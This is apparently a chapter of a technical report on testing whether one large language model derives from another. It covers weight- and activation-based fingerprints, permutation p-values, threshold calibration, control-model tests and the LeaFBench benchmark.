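Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space but not in which directions, so very different matrices can have the same singular values. This may explain why Meta's Llama-2-13b and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14b had a GhostSpec similarity of 0.78, not far below the 0.87 between Qwen2.5-14b and its coding version. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this high score, but the two companies may have used training recipes that produce similar singular values.

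*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes its spectra from the gate matrices in the feed-forward layers. Many recent models have these gates, but the paper does not test the method on models without them.

### The geometry of activations

Fine-tuning can change many weights while leaving the model's internal representation of a text much the same. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to use this by training a classifier on Llama-2-7b's activations to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on activations from fine-tuned copies, but only about 50% of the time on those from unrelated models, no better than guessing. However, a classifier expects a fixed number of activations in a fixed order, so removing or reordering them would break it.

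REEF avoids this by comparing relationships between texts. The tester feeds the same m texts into both models and records their activations at one layer as matrices X and Y, with one row per text. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix K = X·Xᵀ, a table of dot products that shows how similar the model's activations are for every pair of texts. The other model's table is L = Y·Yᵀ. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables agree:

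HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K·H·L·H) / (m − 1)²

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √[HSIC(X, X)·HSIC(Y, Y)]

The matrix H subtracts averages from the tables, and tr multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two centred tables.

Suppose model A has a single activation, with values 1, 0 and −1 for three texts, while model B's values are 2, −1 and −1. A's values are evenly spaced, but B's are the same for the second and third texts, and the two models' CKA is 0.75. If a copier doubled all of A's activations or reversed their signs, the copy's CKA with A would still be 1. The tables that CKA compares have one row and one column per text, so the two models can have different numbers of activations.

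Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 200 texts from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions with true and false answers. At layer 18, the average CKA with Llama-2-7b was 0.997 for derived models and 0.22 for unrelated ones.

Tang and colleagues argue that CKA overstates the similarity of unrelated models. They generated two unrelated sets of random activations, with 200 texts and 8,192 activations per text, and got a CKA of 0.976. With that many random activations, the vectors for different texts are nearly perpendicular. Both tables of similarities between texts then have large values on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so they look alike. For d random activations and m texts, CKA is roughly d / (d + m), which here is 8,192 / 8,392 ≈ 0.976. A corrected formula that ignores the diagonal lowered the result to 0.001.

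Real activations are far from random, so the correction makes less difference to them. Tang and colleagues ran REEF on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models:

| | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Even after the correction, Qwen3-1.7b was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). In a related experiment that used all layers, the seven base models had an average similarity of 0.69, which fell to 0.46 when the researchers replaced their weights with random ones. So part of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and training adds more. Tang and colleagues think models trained on similar data for similar tasks come to represent texts in similar ways.

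These scores are much higher than the 0.22 that Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported for unrelated models, and the choice of protected model may explain much of the gap. When Wang and colleagues ran REEF, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.25 against Llama-2-7b but 0.75 against Mistral-7B, although it derives from neither. Llama-2-7b was the protected model in the original experiment, which may have made REEF look more selective than it is. A tester should therefore measure how unrelated models score against the model in dispute.

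As an alternative, Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes its input. If h_l is the list of activations that enters layer l, the relative change is

r_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

The method also records how r_l changes from one layer to the next and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. All three measurements depend only on the lengths of vectors, which reordering does not change. For each layer, the method subtracts the average over all the texts, so that two models don't match merely because both make larger changes in late layers than in early ones.

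The corrected form of CKA also works on weights. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) combines it with a procedure that aligns the two models' weight matrices. This takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card and needs no training.

### Exact p-values from shuffled copies

None of these scores tells a tester how often independent models would reach it by chance. Zhu and colleagues get a probability from the same symmetry that lets a copier reorder hidden units. Their null hypothesis is

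H₀: θ₁ and θ₂ are independent

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights, and only the starting weights count as random.

Llama models and many others use a gated feed-forward part:

f(x) = D·(σ(G·x) ⊙ (U·x))

G, U and D are the gate, up and down matrices, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. Moving all three to a new position changes the order in which the network adds up its terms, but not the sum.

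Before training, every hidden unit is equally likely to get any given set of random weights, and standard training methods treat units alike regardless of position. If the units' starting weights had been in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A copy of the protected model with its hidden units shuffled is therefore as likely to result from training as the original.

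If the suspect model was trained independently, the order of its units is unrelated to the order in the protected model, so the protected model should be no closer to it than the shuffled copies are. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, its 500th unit still resembles the protected model's 500th unit. Shuffling breaks that correspondence, so the protected model will be closer to the suspect than the shuffled copies are.

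The tester makes T shuffled copies, measures the distance from each to the suspect, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies at least as close as the real model) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies there are 100 models to rank, including the real one. Under the null hypothesis, the real model is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it comes first with a probability of exactly 1/100. The p-value can't fall below 0.01, even if the real model is a thousand times closer than the best copy, because only its rank counts. Getting down to one in a million would take 999,999 copies, each of which the tester has to compare with the suspect. (The printed algorithm would return 0 instead of 0.01 for a first-place result, but the theorem and the reported results use 0.01.)

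Ranking the distance between two models against the distances to shuffled copies also corrects for differences in scale. Earlier researchers had rejected raw distance between weights as unreliable because some related models are farther apart than unrelated ones. A heavily fine-tuned model may be far from its parent but still closer to it than to any shuffled copy of the parent.

### Matching units to remove the limit

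Zhu and colleagues avoid the 0.01 limit by asking whether the hidden units of the two models line up in their original order:

1. Compare every row of the protected model's U with every row of the suspect's U, using cosine similarity.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the positions of the paired rows, r = 1 − 6·Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h·(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of the suspect's unit paired with unit i.
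4. Convert r to t = r·√[(h − 2) / (1 − r²)] and look up the probability of a value at least that large in a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2 and 5 with their counterparts but swaps 3 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, t is about 3.58 and p is about 0.019. The t-distribution is a rough approximation with so few units. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 give an r of at least 0.9, so the exact p is 5/120, or about 0.042. Real models have thousands of units per layer, so the approximation is much better for them.

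Under the null hypothesis, every pairing is equally likely. The tester knows how rank correlations are distributed for random orders, so they don't need shuffled copies, and p can be as small as the data allow.

The procedure can pair units by their activations instead of their weights. Zhu and colleagues used random tokens as input for this version, but the p-value is valid for any input, so the test does not depend on a secret key.

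Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them by comparing −2·Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002. Combining the p-values this way is valid because the tester can shuffle the units of each layer separately, which makes the p-values independent under the null hypothesis.

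### Results on Llama models and Miqu

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B design, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation shows that 69 of these pairs are related, and the tests identified all of them. The results for Llama-2-7b show the difference between the methods:

| Compared with Llama-2-7b | Relation | p, 99 shuffled copies | p, matched weights | p, matched activations |
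|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | derived | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| CodeLlama-7B | derived | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Llemma-7B | derived | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |

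The value 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ is about the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle at full precision. At that level, an error is far more likely to come from a mislabelled file or a broken assumption than from chance.

Llemma is the hardest case in the table. Its developers started from CodeLlama, itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. In total, the weights went through another 750 billion tokens of training after Llama 2, 37.5% of Llama 2's original amount. The test still showed conclusively that Llemma and Llama 2 are related. Comparing output probabilities was misleading, because CodeLlama's differed more from Llama 2's than did those of LLaMA-7B and Amber, which were trained independently.

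The researchers also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Against Llama-2-70b, the matched-weights test again gave a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. Two other models with the same design, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. The test is symmetric, so it cannot show which model came from the other. The conclusion that Miqu came from Llama 2 depends on what people know about the models' histories.

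To check for false matches, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the matched-weights test gave a p-value of 0.819 and the matched-activations test gave 0.141, so neither detected a relationship. This is an advantage over behavioural fingerprints, which can become more similar when models share training data.

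### What breaks the exact guarantee

The guarantee would fail if the owner trained the protected model in a way that treated hidden units differently according to their position, for example by giving them different learning rates. A slightly more general version of the theorem still holds with dropout, which switches off random units during training, because every unit has the same chance of being switched off.

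The suspect model's developer can hide a real relationship by shuffling, but shuffling cannot make an independent model look derived, because the theorem holds no matter how the developer trained the suspect model.

However, a dishonest owner could create a false match by pairing the units of their own model with those of a competitor's published model, then reordering their own to fit. Reordering would not change the model's outputs, but the units would line up almost perfectly, and the test would return a tiny p-value even though the two models were independent. A judge would need evidence, such as a dated copy of the weights, that the owner had fixed the order of the units before seeing the competitor's model.

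The matching test also requires both models to have the same number of hidden units, which rules out many pruned models.

### Aligning units across different designs

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for suspect models whose developers may have shuffled the hidden units or changed the design. It relies on the gated structure, in which each hidden unit has a row in both G and U. A copier who moved one of these rows without the other would change the model's output.

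The tester therefore pairs the two models' units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and calculates the rank correlation between the two pairings. Suppose a copier has moved units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2. Both pairings will match 1 with 3, 2 with 1 and 3 with 2, so they agree perfectly despite the reordering. For independent models, the two pairings should be unrelated. The forgery described above would fail this test, because reordering the owner's units changes both pairings in the same way.

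The drawback is that the p-value is no longer exact. For example, both pairings might match an unusually active unit with the same partner even if the models are independent. In practice, the values for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be, while every related pair among the 21 models scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. But 141 pairs are too few to confirm that independent models would produce a value of one in a billion or less only once in a billion cases.

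The two models trained on the same data give some reason for caution. The second test's p-value fell at each checkpoint, from 0.809 after 100 million tokens to 0.443, 0.343 and finally 0.027 after 18 billion. This may be chance, since about 10% of sets of four independent p-values would contain at least one that low. But developers now train models on trillions of tokens, so it would be useful to know whether the decline continues.

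Zhu and colleagues also simulated a copier who rebuilds parts of the model. They replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward parts in turn with one that started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the original part's outputs. The second test still linked every replacement to Llama 2, with values from about 10⁻²⁶ down to 10⁻⁶¹⁴. This is useful to an owner, but it fits poorly with the null hypothesis, which counts a network with its own random start as independent even if it was trained on another's outputs. The second test apparently detects close imitation of a layer as well as inherited weights. A student model trained only on a teacher's final answers imitates the teacher's layers much less closely, so ordinary distillation may not trigger the test.

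The same effect lets the tester compare models without gates, such as GPT-2, by training a gated stand-in to imitate a feed-forward part of each model and then comparing the stand-ins. The result was about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, compared with 0.36 for GPT-2 and the independently trained original GPT.

The second test can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to 28 and from 14,336 hidden units per layer to 8,192. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and counted a pair as a match if the test gave a value below 0.0001. If these values behave like p-values, the 896 comparisons should produce only about 0.09 false matches. The matches identified which layers Meta had kept, and the pairing of units in the first layer suggested that Meta had picked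 units from across the layer instead of keeping the first 8,192.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) tries to recover the transformation itself. According to Shao and colleagues, the method splits each weight matrix into a rotation and a stretch, compares the rotations, and calculates a p-value for the match.

All these tests require the suspect's weights or activations, which Moonshot AI would not have had for Composer 2. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests that instead use the order of the protected model's training data. If that order was random, an independent model's behaviour should be unrelated to it. The tests need either a lot of text from the suspect or a set of retrained models, and an outside judge would have to see at least part of the training order. The paper suggests that an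 owner who wants to keep the training data private could disclose only the order of the Wikipedia articles in it.

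## Setting the threshold

Zhu and colleagues get exact p-values from the symmetry of a network's hidden units, but most extractors give the tester only a distance or a score. To interpret that number, the tester needs to know how independent models score. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same unfinished sentences and counted how often both chose the same next token. Small pretrained models agreed 33% of the time on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed 64% of the time. A suspect that agrees with the protected model on half the sentences could be a heavily fine-tuned copy or an unrelated model that learned from similar text.

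A threshold that suits one set of models can also fail on another. REEF, the method that compares activations, came without a threshold, so Qiu, Zeng and colleagues chose 0.65 based on its scores for 281 labelled pairs in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). But the unrelated pairs that Tang and colleagues tested with REEF had an average score of 0.718, so a threshold of 0.65 would classify a typical one as derived.

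### Calibrating on labelled models

A tester can set the threshold by scoring models whose origins are known and picking the value that best separates derived models from independent ones. There are several ways to define "best". Suppose similarity scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for independent models, and a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for derived models. The derived models' scores vary more because some have had much more fine-tuning than others.

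| Rule | Threshold | Independent models flagged | Derived models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 0.375 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 0.40 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| False positive rate fixed at 0.1% | 0.455 | 0.1% | 17% |

The equal error rate is convenient for summarising a method in one figure, but it is a poor basis for setting the threshold for accusations. For Bruckner's test of favourite numbers and colours, that threshold would flag 7.3% of independent models.

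Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of independent models that the test correctly classifies as independent. Here it peaks at 0.40, where the two curves cross. *iSeal* (2025), which trains a fingerprint into the model, also sets its threshold where two curves cross, to minimise the expected error. Its curves come from a single model before and after fingerprinting, so the threshold may be too low to exclude unrelated models that score higher than the original model did before fingerprinting.

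Both of these rules treat a false accusation as no worse than a missed copy. An owner who is about to accuse a competitor in public would do better to fix a low false positive rate and accept more misses. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) has a simple formula for this, based on the scores of models known to be unrelated:

τ = μ + z·σ

Here μ is the mean of those scores, σ is their standard deviation and z controls how strict the test is. If the scores follow a bell curve, a z of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If the tester knows nothing about the shape of the distribution, the rate could be as high as 1 / (1 + 2.33²), or about 16%. From a handful of validation models, the tester can roughly locate the middle of the distribution but learns very little about its upper tail, which determines how many unrelated models the test flags.

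Calibration also depends on correct labels. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena list Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B among their pretrained models, with 61% agreement, although Sailor's developers had started from Qwen1.5. A tester who raised the threshold to classify that pair as unrelated would miss a real case of descent.

### A threshold that failed on new pairs

Before the formal data collection, Chen divided 24 pairs of endpoints into 12 development pairs, used to set the threshold for matching token counts, and 12 held-out pairs, used to test it. In each half, the two endpoints came from the same named family in six pairs and from different families in the other six. Each pair's final score was the average of three runs.

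Among the development pairs, same-family pairs scored between 0.789 and 1, and different-family pairs between 0.267 and 0.533. Any threshold in the gap has a balanced accuracy of 1, so Chen averaged the tied candidates. These were apparently the midpoint of the gap (0.661) and the lowest same-family score (0.789), which average 0.725. Chen then froze the threshold and published a cryptographic hash of the calibration file so that others could check that it hadn't changed.

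In the development results, two Qwen3 models scored from 0.667 to 1 in different runs, so a tester who ran the comparison only once might have placed them below the threshold.

On the held-out pairs, the results were much worse:

| | Development pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a valid score | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs recognised | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Different-family pairs cleared | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
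| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A run was valid only if both endpoints returned counts for at least 24 of the 30 texts, and a pair needed three valid runs. These requirements excluded two same-family pairs and four different-family pairs. The true positive rate on the remaining same-family pairs was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.85. The test cleared both remaining different-family pairs, but with only two pairs, the true negative rate could be as low as 0.34.

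The two misses were the Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4 pairs. The DeepSeek miss is especially awkward because DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.789 as a development pair, and the held-out pair consisted of dated versions of the same two products.

A different threshold would not have made the method work. The held-out DeepSeek pair scored 0.43, lower than at least one development pair from different families, so a threshold low enough to accept it would have caused a false positive. A threshold of 0.54 would have accepted the Qwen pair without any errors on the development pairs, but there was no reason to choose it before seeing the held-out scores. Chen notes that any revised threshold would have to be tested on new pairs.

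The underlying problem was that the score measured something narrower than the label described. Matching token counts show that two endpoints split text and wrap requests the same way, but a developer can change the splitting or the wrapping within one product family. More development pairs would have helped only if some had included such changes. An owner who calibrates a fingerprint on lightly fine-tuned copies runs the same risk if the suspect model has had as much further training as Composer 2.

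### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a tester tries a threshold on 30 independent models and flags none of them. The observed false positive rate is zero, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%. If it were 9.5%, all 30 models would pass about 5% of the time, since 0.905 to the power of 30 is about 0.05. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, use the general formula for this upper limit at 95% confidence:

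upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of tests without a false positive.

| Independent models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Chen's held-out test, which had two pairs of models from different families, and the second to the largest group of independent models in the TCF experiments. To support a claimed false positive rate of one in a thousand, a tester would need to test almost 3,000 independent models without an error.

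Counting pairs instead of models makes the sample look bigger than it is. Bruckner's 165 models form 27,060 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 328 of them, so one unusual model can cause hundreds of errors.

The formula also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of the models an owner might accuse. Results from 30 models that other companies trained on other data are weak evidence about a competitor's model trained on the same web pages and synthetic examples as the owner's. A tester can also guarantee no false positives among the 30 models by setting the threshold just above their highest score. Even if the next independent model came from the same population, it would have a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding that threshold.

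### Comparing the suspect with control models

Nikolić and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by measuring how similar the suspect is to models it does not come from. These control models should resemble the protected model in purpose and ability. If the suspect is significantly closer to the protected model than to every control, the verdict is "derived". The test needs only text from each model:

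1. Choose T unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words at random, avoiding any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. Record the token that each model is most likely to produce next. If a service samples its answers randomly, send the sentence several times and take the most common one.
3. Calculate μ, the share of sentences on which the suspect agrees with the protected model, and μᵢ, the share on which it agrees with control i.
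4. For each control, test the null hypothesis μ ≤ μᵢ with a z-test, which compares two proportions.
5. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With c controls, compare the k-th p-value with 0.05 / (c − k + 1), and return "derived" only if every p-value is within its limit.

Step 5 is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false rejection across several tests at 5% or less. The usual formula for the z-test in step 4 is

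z = (μ − μᵢ) / √[2·m·(1 − m) / T]

where m is the average of μ and μᵢ.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the protected model on 52% of 1,000 sentences, with one control on 41%, and with a second control on 50%. For the first control, m is 0.465, the denominator is about 0.0223, and z is about 4.9. The p-value is about 0.0000004, far below the limit of 0.025 for the smaller of the two p-values. For the second control, z is only about 0.9 and the p-value is about 0.19. This is above the limit of 0.05, so the comparison with the second control prevents the verdict.

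The correction matters less than it seems because the verdict depends mostly on an ordinary 5% test against the control closest to the suspect. That control has the largest p-value, which the procedure compares with the full 0.05.

The z-test also treats the two agreement rates as coming from separate sets of sentences, although both come from the same 1,000. Suppose the protected model and the second control both agree with the suspect on the same 450 sentences. The protected model alone agrees on another 70, and the control alone on another 50. A paired test uses only these 120 sentences, giving z = 20 / √120 ≈ 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.03, so the second control would no longer prevent the verdict. Testers should choose between the two tests before they see the data.

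#### What the test found

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections totalling more than 600 models, which have between 30 million and 4 billion weights each. Collection A has 10 popular pretrained models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. Collection B is more mixed and has 57 pretrained models and 383 known derivations. The tester had to identify each model's parent among all the pretrained models in the collection, which also served as the controls.

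With 3,000 sentences, the precision was 90–95% and the recall 80–90%. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, which would fall if derived models were rarer among the suspects, and recall is the true positive rate. The results for smaller numbers of sentences show a trade-off:

| Sentences | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
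| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Using more sentences lowered the precision, although more data usually makes a statistical test more reliable. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of sentences. In the example, an agreement of 0.52 against 0.50 becomes significant at about 3,400 sentences. The difference is then probably real, but it could come from similar training data as easily as from descent. With few sentences, only large differences pass the test, and those are more often due to descent.

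Recall also has an upper limit. The true parent was the model closest to the suspect in 93% of cases in collection A and 89% in collection B. In the rest, another pretrained model was closer, and the method would not identify the right one however many sentences it used.

In a separate experiment, the tester only had to confirm or reject one named parent. Precision rose to almost 100%, but the researchers had picked the false parents at random, so the test made an error only when it picked a wrong parent and that parent was also the one named. With 10 pretrained models and a precision of 95% in the harder task, their formula gives 100 − 5/9, or about 99.4%. Real owners accuse models that already look like their own, which are the ones most likely to produce a false match.

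The tester can save queries by choosing sentences on which the pretrained models tend to disagree. Using 500 of these sentences gave similar accuracy to using 3,000 random ones. The researchers point out that sentences chosen this way are not independent, so the guarantees of the z-test no longer apply.

#### When the controls are wrong

The method's precision depends on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues drew four controls at random, precision fell to 55% in collection A and below 10% in collection B. Many models in collection B are specialised, for example in medicine or code, so four random controls often included no similar model. A coding model's outputs will agree more with another coding model's than with those of four general chatbots, even if neither coding model was derived from the other.

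Controls can also be too closely related to the protected model. A control that descends from it will agree with a true copy about as much as the protected model does, so the test will miss the copy. For Composer 2, good controls would be recent coding models of similar ability that were not built from Kimi K2.5. Outsiders may find it hard to confirm what a model was built from, since Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2.

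Searching a whole catalogue for a suspect's parent creates another problem. If a test has a 5% false positive rate for each candidate, and the errors are independent, 50 unrelated candidates will produce at least one false match 92% of the time. Qiu and colleagues saw something like this with REEF at their threshold of 0.65. With 50 candidates, it apparently cleared only about one in ten suspects that had no parent among them. (They call the figure "recall", but their explanation fits the share of clean suspects that the test cleared.)

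Qiu and colleagues' alternative tests all the candidates together. It repeatedly shuffles the suspect's distances among the candidates within each prompt, then counts how often any candidate stands out as much as the closest one did in the real data. If this happens in at most 5% of shuffles, the closest candidate is added to the list of sources, and the test is repeated on the rest. With 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. They also retested the control-model method on single pairs and got 0.97 precision and 0.89 recall, close to the original results.

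Shuffling is less justified here than in the weight tests of Zhu and colleagues, where training treats hidden units alike. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect, which is rarely true even of unrelated models, as the range from 33% to 64% agreement suggests. A small p-value therefore shows that one candidate is closer than the others, but not that descent is the reason.

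### Counting matches against chance

With a targeted fingerprint, the tester can ask how likely an independent model would be to give so many of the recorded answers. If each of n prompts has the same probability p of a match, and the prompts are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability of k or more matches:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

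C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. TCF's key has 20 questions with four options each. How strong 12 matches are as evidence depends on p, the probability that an independent model chooses the recorded letter. If p is 0.25, the model will get 12 or more matches with a probability of about 0.001. If p is 0.4, that probability rises to about 0.057.

It is tempting to assume that p is 1/4 because there are four options, but language models don't choose letters at random. The owner has picked a letter that the protected model normally avoids, which other models may avoid too, and has then added a prefix that may push them towards it. Wu and colleagues measured average match rates for independent models that ranged from 10% to 31%, depending on the protected model. The number of matches needed for a false positive rate of at most 0.1% varies accordingly:

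| Match rate of independent models | Chance of 12 or more matches in 20 | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Qwen3-1.7B Instruct) | less than 0.000001 | 8 |
| 25% (random guessing) | 0.0009 | 12 |
| 31% (Qwen3-1.7B Base) | 0.008 | 14 |
| 40% | 0.057 | 16 |

The 14-match threshold would miss many derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B Base, which gave 13.5 of the recorded letters on average, even though TCF had a perfect AUC for this model. A threshold of 8 separated the two groups in the experiment, but it would have a false positive rate of about 26% for a new model with a match rate of 31%.

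An average match rate also hides differences between independent models. The closest independent models gave seven matches in 20, or 35%, but a model with a true match rate of 50% would give seven or fewer about 13% of the time. A cautious owner should therefore calculate with the highest plausible rate for the suspect, not the average.

#### Prompts that succeed or fail together

The binomial formula also requires the prompts to be independent. TCF's 20 questions come from four subjects, five from each. In an extreme case, an independent model would match either all five questions in a subject or none of them, with a 1/4 probability of matching all five in each subject. It would get 12 or more matches if it matched at least three of the four subjects, which has a probability of 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴, or about 0.05. That is more than 50 times the 0.0009 for independent prompts.

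Real prompts will be less closely linked, but some dependence is likely. A model that defaults to D on confusing questions will match every prompt whose recorded letter is D. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the questions, the normal answers and the recorded letters. A tester can look for remaining dependence by checking whether the scores of independent models vary more than the formula predicts.

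Wu and colleagues also give a bound on the error rates that assumes independent prompts:

P(error) ≤ exp(−n·(a − b)² / 2)

Here a is the lowest expected match rate for derived models, b is the highest for independent ones, and the threshold is halfway between them. Even with the average rates for Qwen3-1.7B Base, 0.67 and 0.31, the bound for 20 prompts is about 28%, too high to be useful to an owner. About 72 prompts would lower it to 1%. The paper presents the halfway threshold as a theoretical result because nobody knows these rates for a new suspect. For actual use, it advises owners to register a threshold in advance and, if possible, to calibrate it on independent models that are not among the suspects.

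#### Match rates fixed by design

Some schemes reduce the need to estimate p by building randomness into the key. In Chain & Hash, a trained-in fingerprint by Russinovich, Cai and Salem, a cryptographic hash assigns each of ten secret prompts one of 256 possible answers, and a positive verdict requires at least two matches. A model that picked answers from the list at random would get two or more right about 0.07% of the time, and an unrelated model would seldom give an answer from the list. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* also relies on randomness, in its case the random order of the training data. Its tests of more than 40 fine-tuned models used no control models and gave p-values of about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

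PROSE, the method from *The Shape of Ownership*, has no such built-in rate. The owner trains the model to end its answers to maths problems with a sentence that follows one of four private patterns of meaning. An ordinary model might use one of these patterns by accident, so Sun and colleagues tested three unmarked models on 100 maths problems each and found no matches. By the formula for clean records, each model's match rate could still be as high as 2.95%.

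They then used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count is likely to exceed its expected value, to find a threshold with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%:

threshold = 100 × 0.0295 + √[(100 / 2)·ln 1000] ≈ 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5

Rounded up, this gives a threshold of 22 matches in 100. The exact binomial formula would require only 10, so Hoeffding's inequality leaves a large safety margin. Even an independent model that matched 10% of the time would have only about a 0.0003 probability of reaching 22. The higher threshold makes very little difference to PROSE's ability to detect marked models, because they gave between 96 and 100 matches before any modification.

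The weak point is that Sun and colleagues tested only three control models. They decided against pooling the results into 300 clean responses, because that would assume the three models had the same match rate. But the 2.95% limit still applies only to how those three models answer maths problems. A fourth model might habitually end its answers with one of the private patterns, perhaps because its developer trained it on text from the same teacher model. For estimating how many independent models would fail the test, the sample size is three, and the upper limit on the false positive rate is 63%.

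## Checking a scheme against modified models

A threshold that works on unmodified copies may fail once someone has fine-tuned, merged or compressed the suspect model, or added a system prompt. To test this, a tester needs derived models with a known history and independent models that could be mistaken for derivatives.

Hong and colleagues trained SimPrint's question-and-answer pairs into three models, then made the derived models themselves by fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, pruning, and quantizing to 8 and 4 bits. They also merged each marked model with a fine-tuned relative, raising the marked model's share from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. A tester can use a series like this to see how much change the fingerprint tolerates. One of their system prompts is an instruction to answer only in English, whatever the language of the question. This would disrupt Bruckner's one-word questions,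 which are in four languages.

A tester can instead collect derivatives that other developers have published, as Shao and colleagues did for LeaFBench. The tester then has less control over each change but gets models closer to those an owner would encounter.

A test without independent models can be badly misleading. Tang and colleagues measured robustness by comparing each derived model with its source and counting a higher similarity as better. An extractor that gave every model the same fingerprint would get a perfect score. *SELF* (2025) lists such similarity scores for six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b. REEF, which compares activations, stayed above 0.99 on all six, while HuRef, which compares products of weights, fell to 0.23 on the most heavily trained one. Yet HuRef did much better than REEF on LeaFBench. HuRef's scores for independent models are close to zero, so 0.23 is still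 clearly higher, whereas REEF often gives independent models high scores.

### What LeaFBench contains

LeaFBench has seven base models with between 1.1 and 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), two generations of Llama (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and TinyLlama-1.1B. Shao and colleagues took derivatives of each from Hugging Face, then ran the seven instruction-tuned versions under various settings. They sort the results into 13 techniques:

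| Technique | Model instances |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only (base models) | 6 |
| Instruction tuning | 7 |
| Further fine-tuning | 18 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 9 |
| Quantization | 9 |
| Merging | 9 |
| Distillation | 7 |
| General system prompts | 14 |
| Role-playing prompts | 14 |
| Prompts for step-by-step reasoning | 14 |
| Sampling settings | 21 |
| Retrieved documents | 7 |
| Reworded questions or noise in the logits | 14 |

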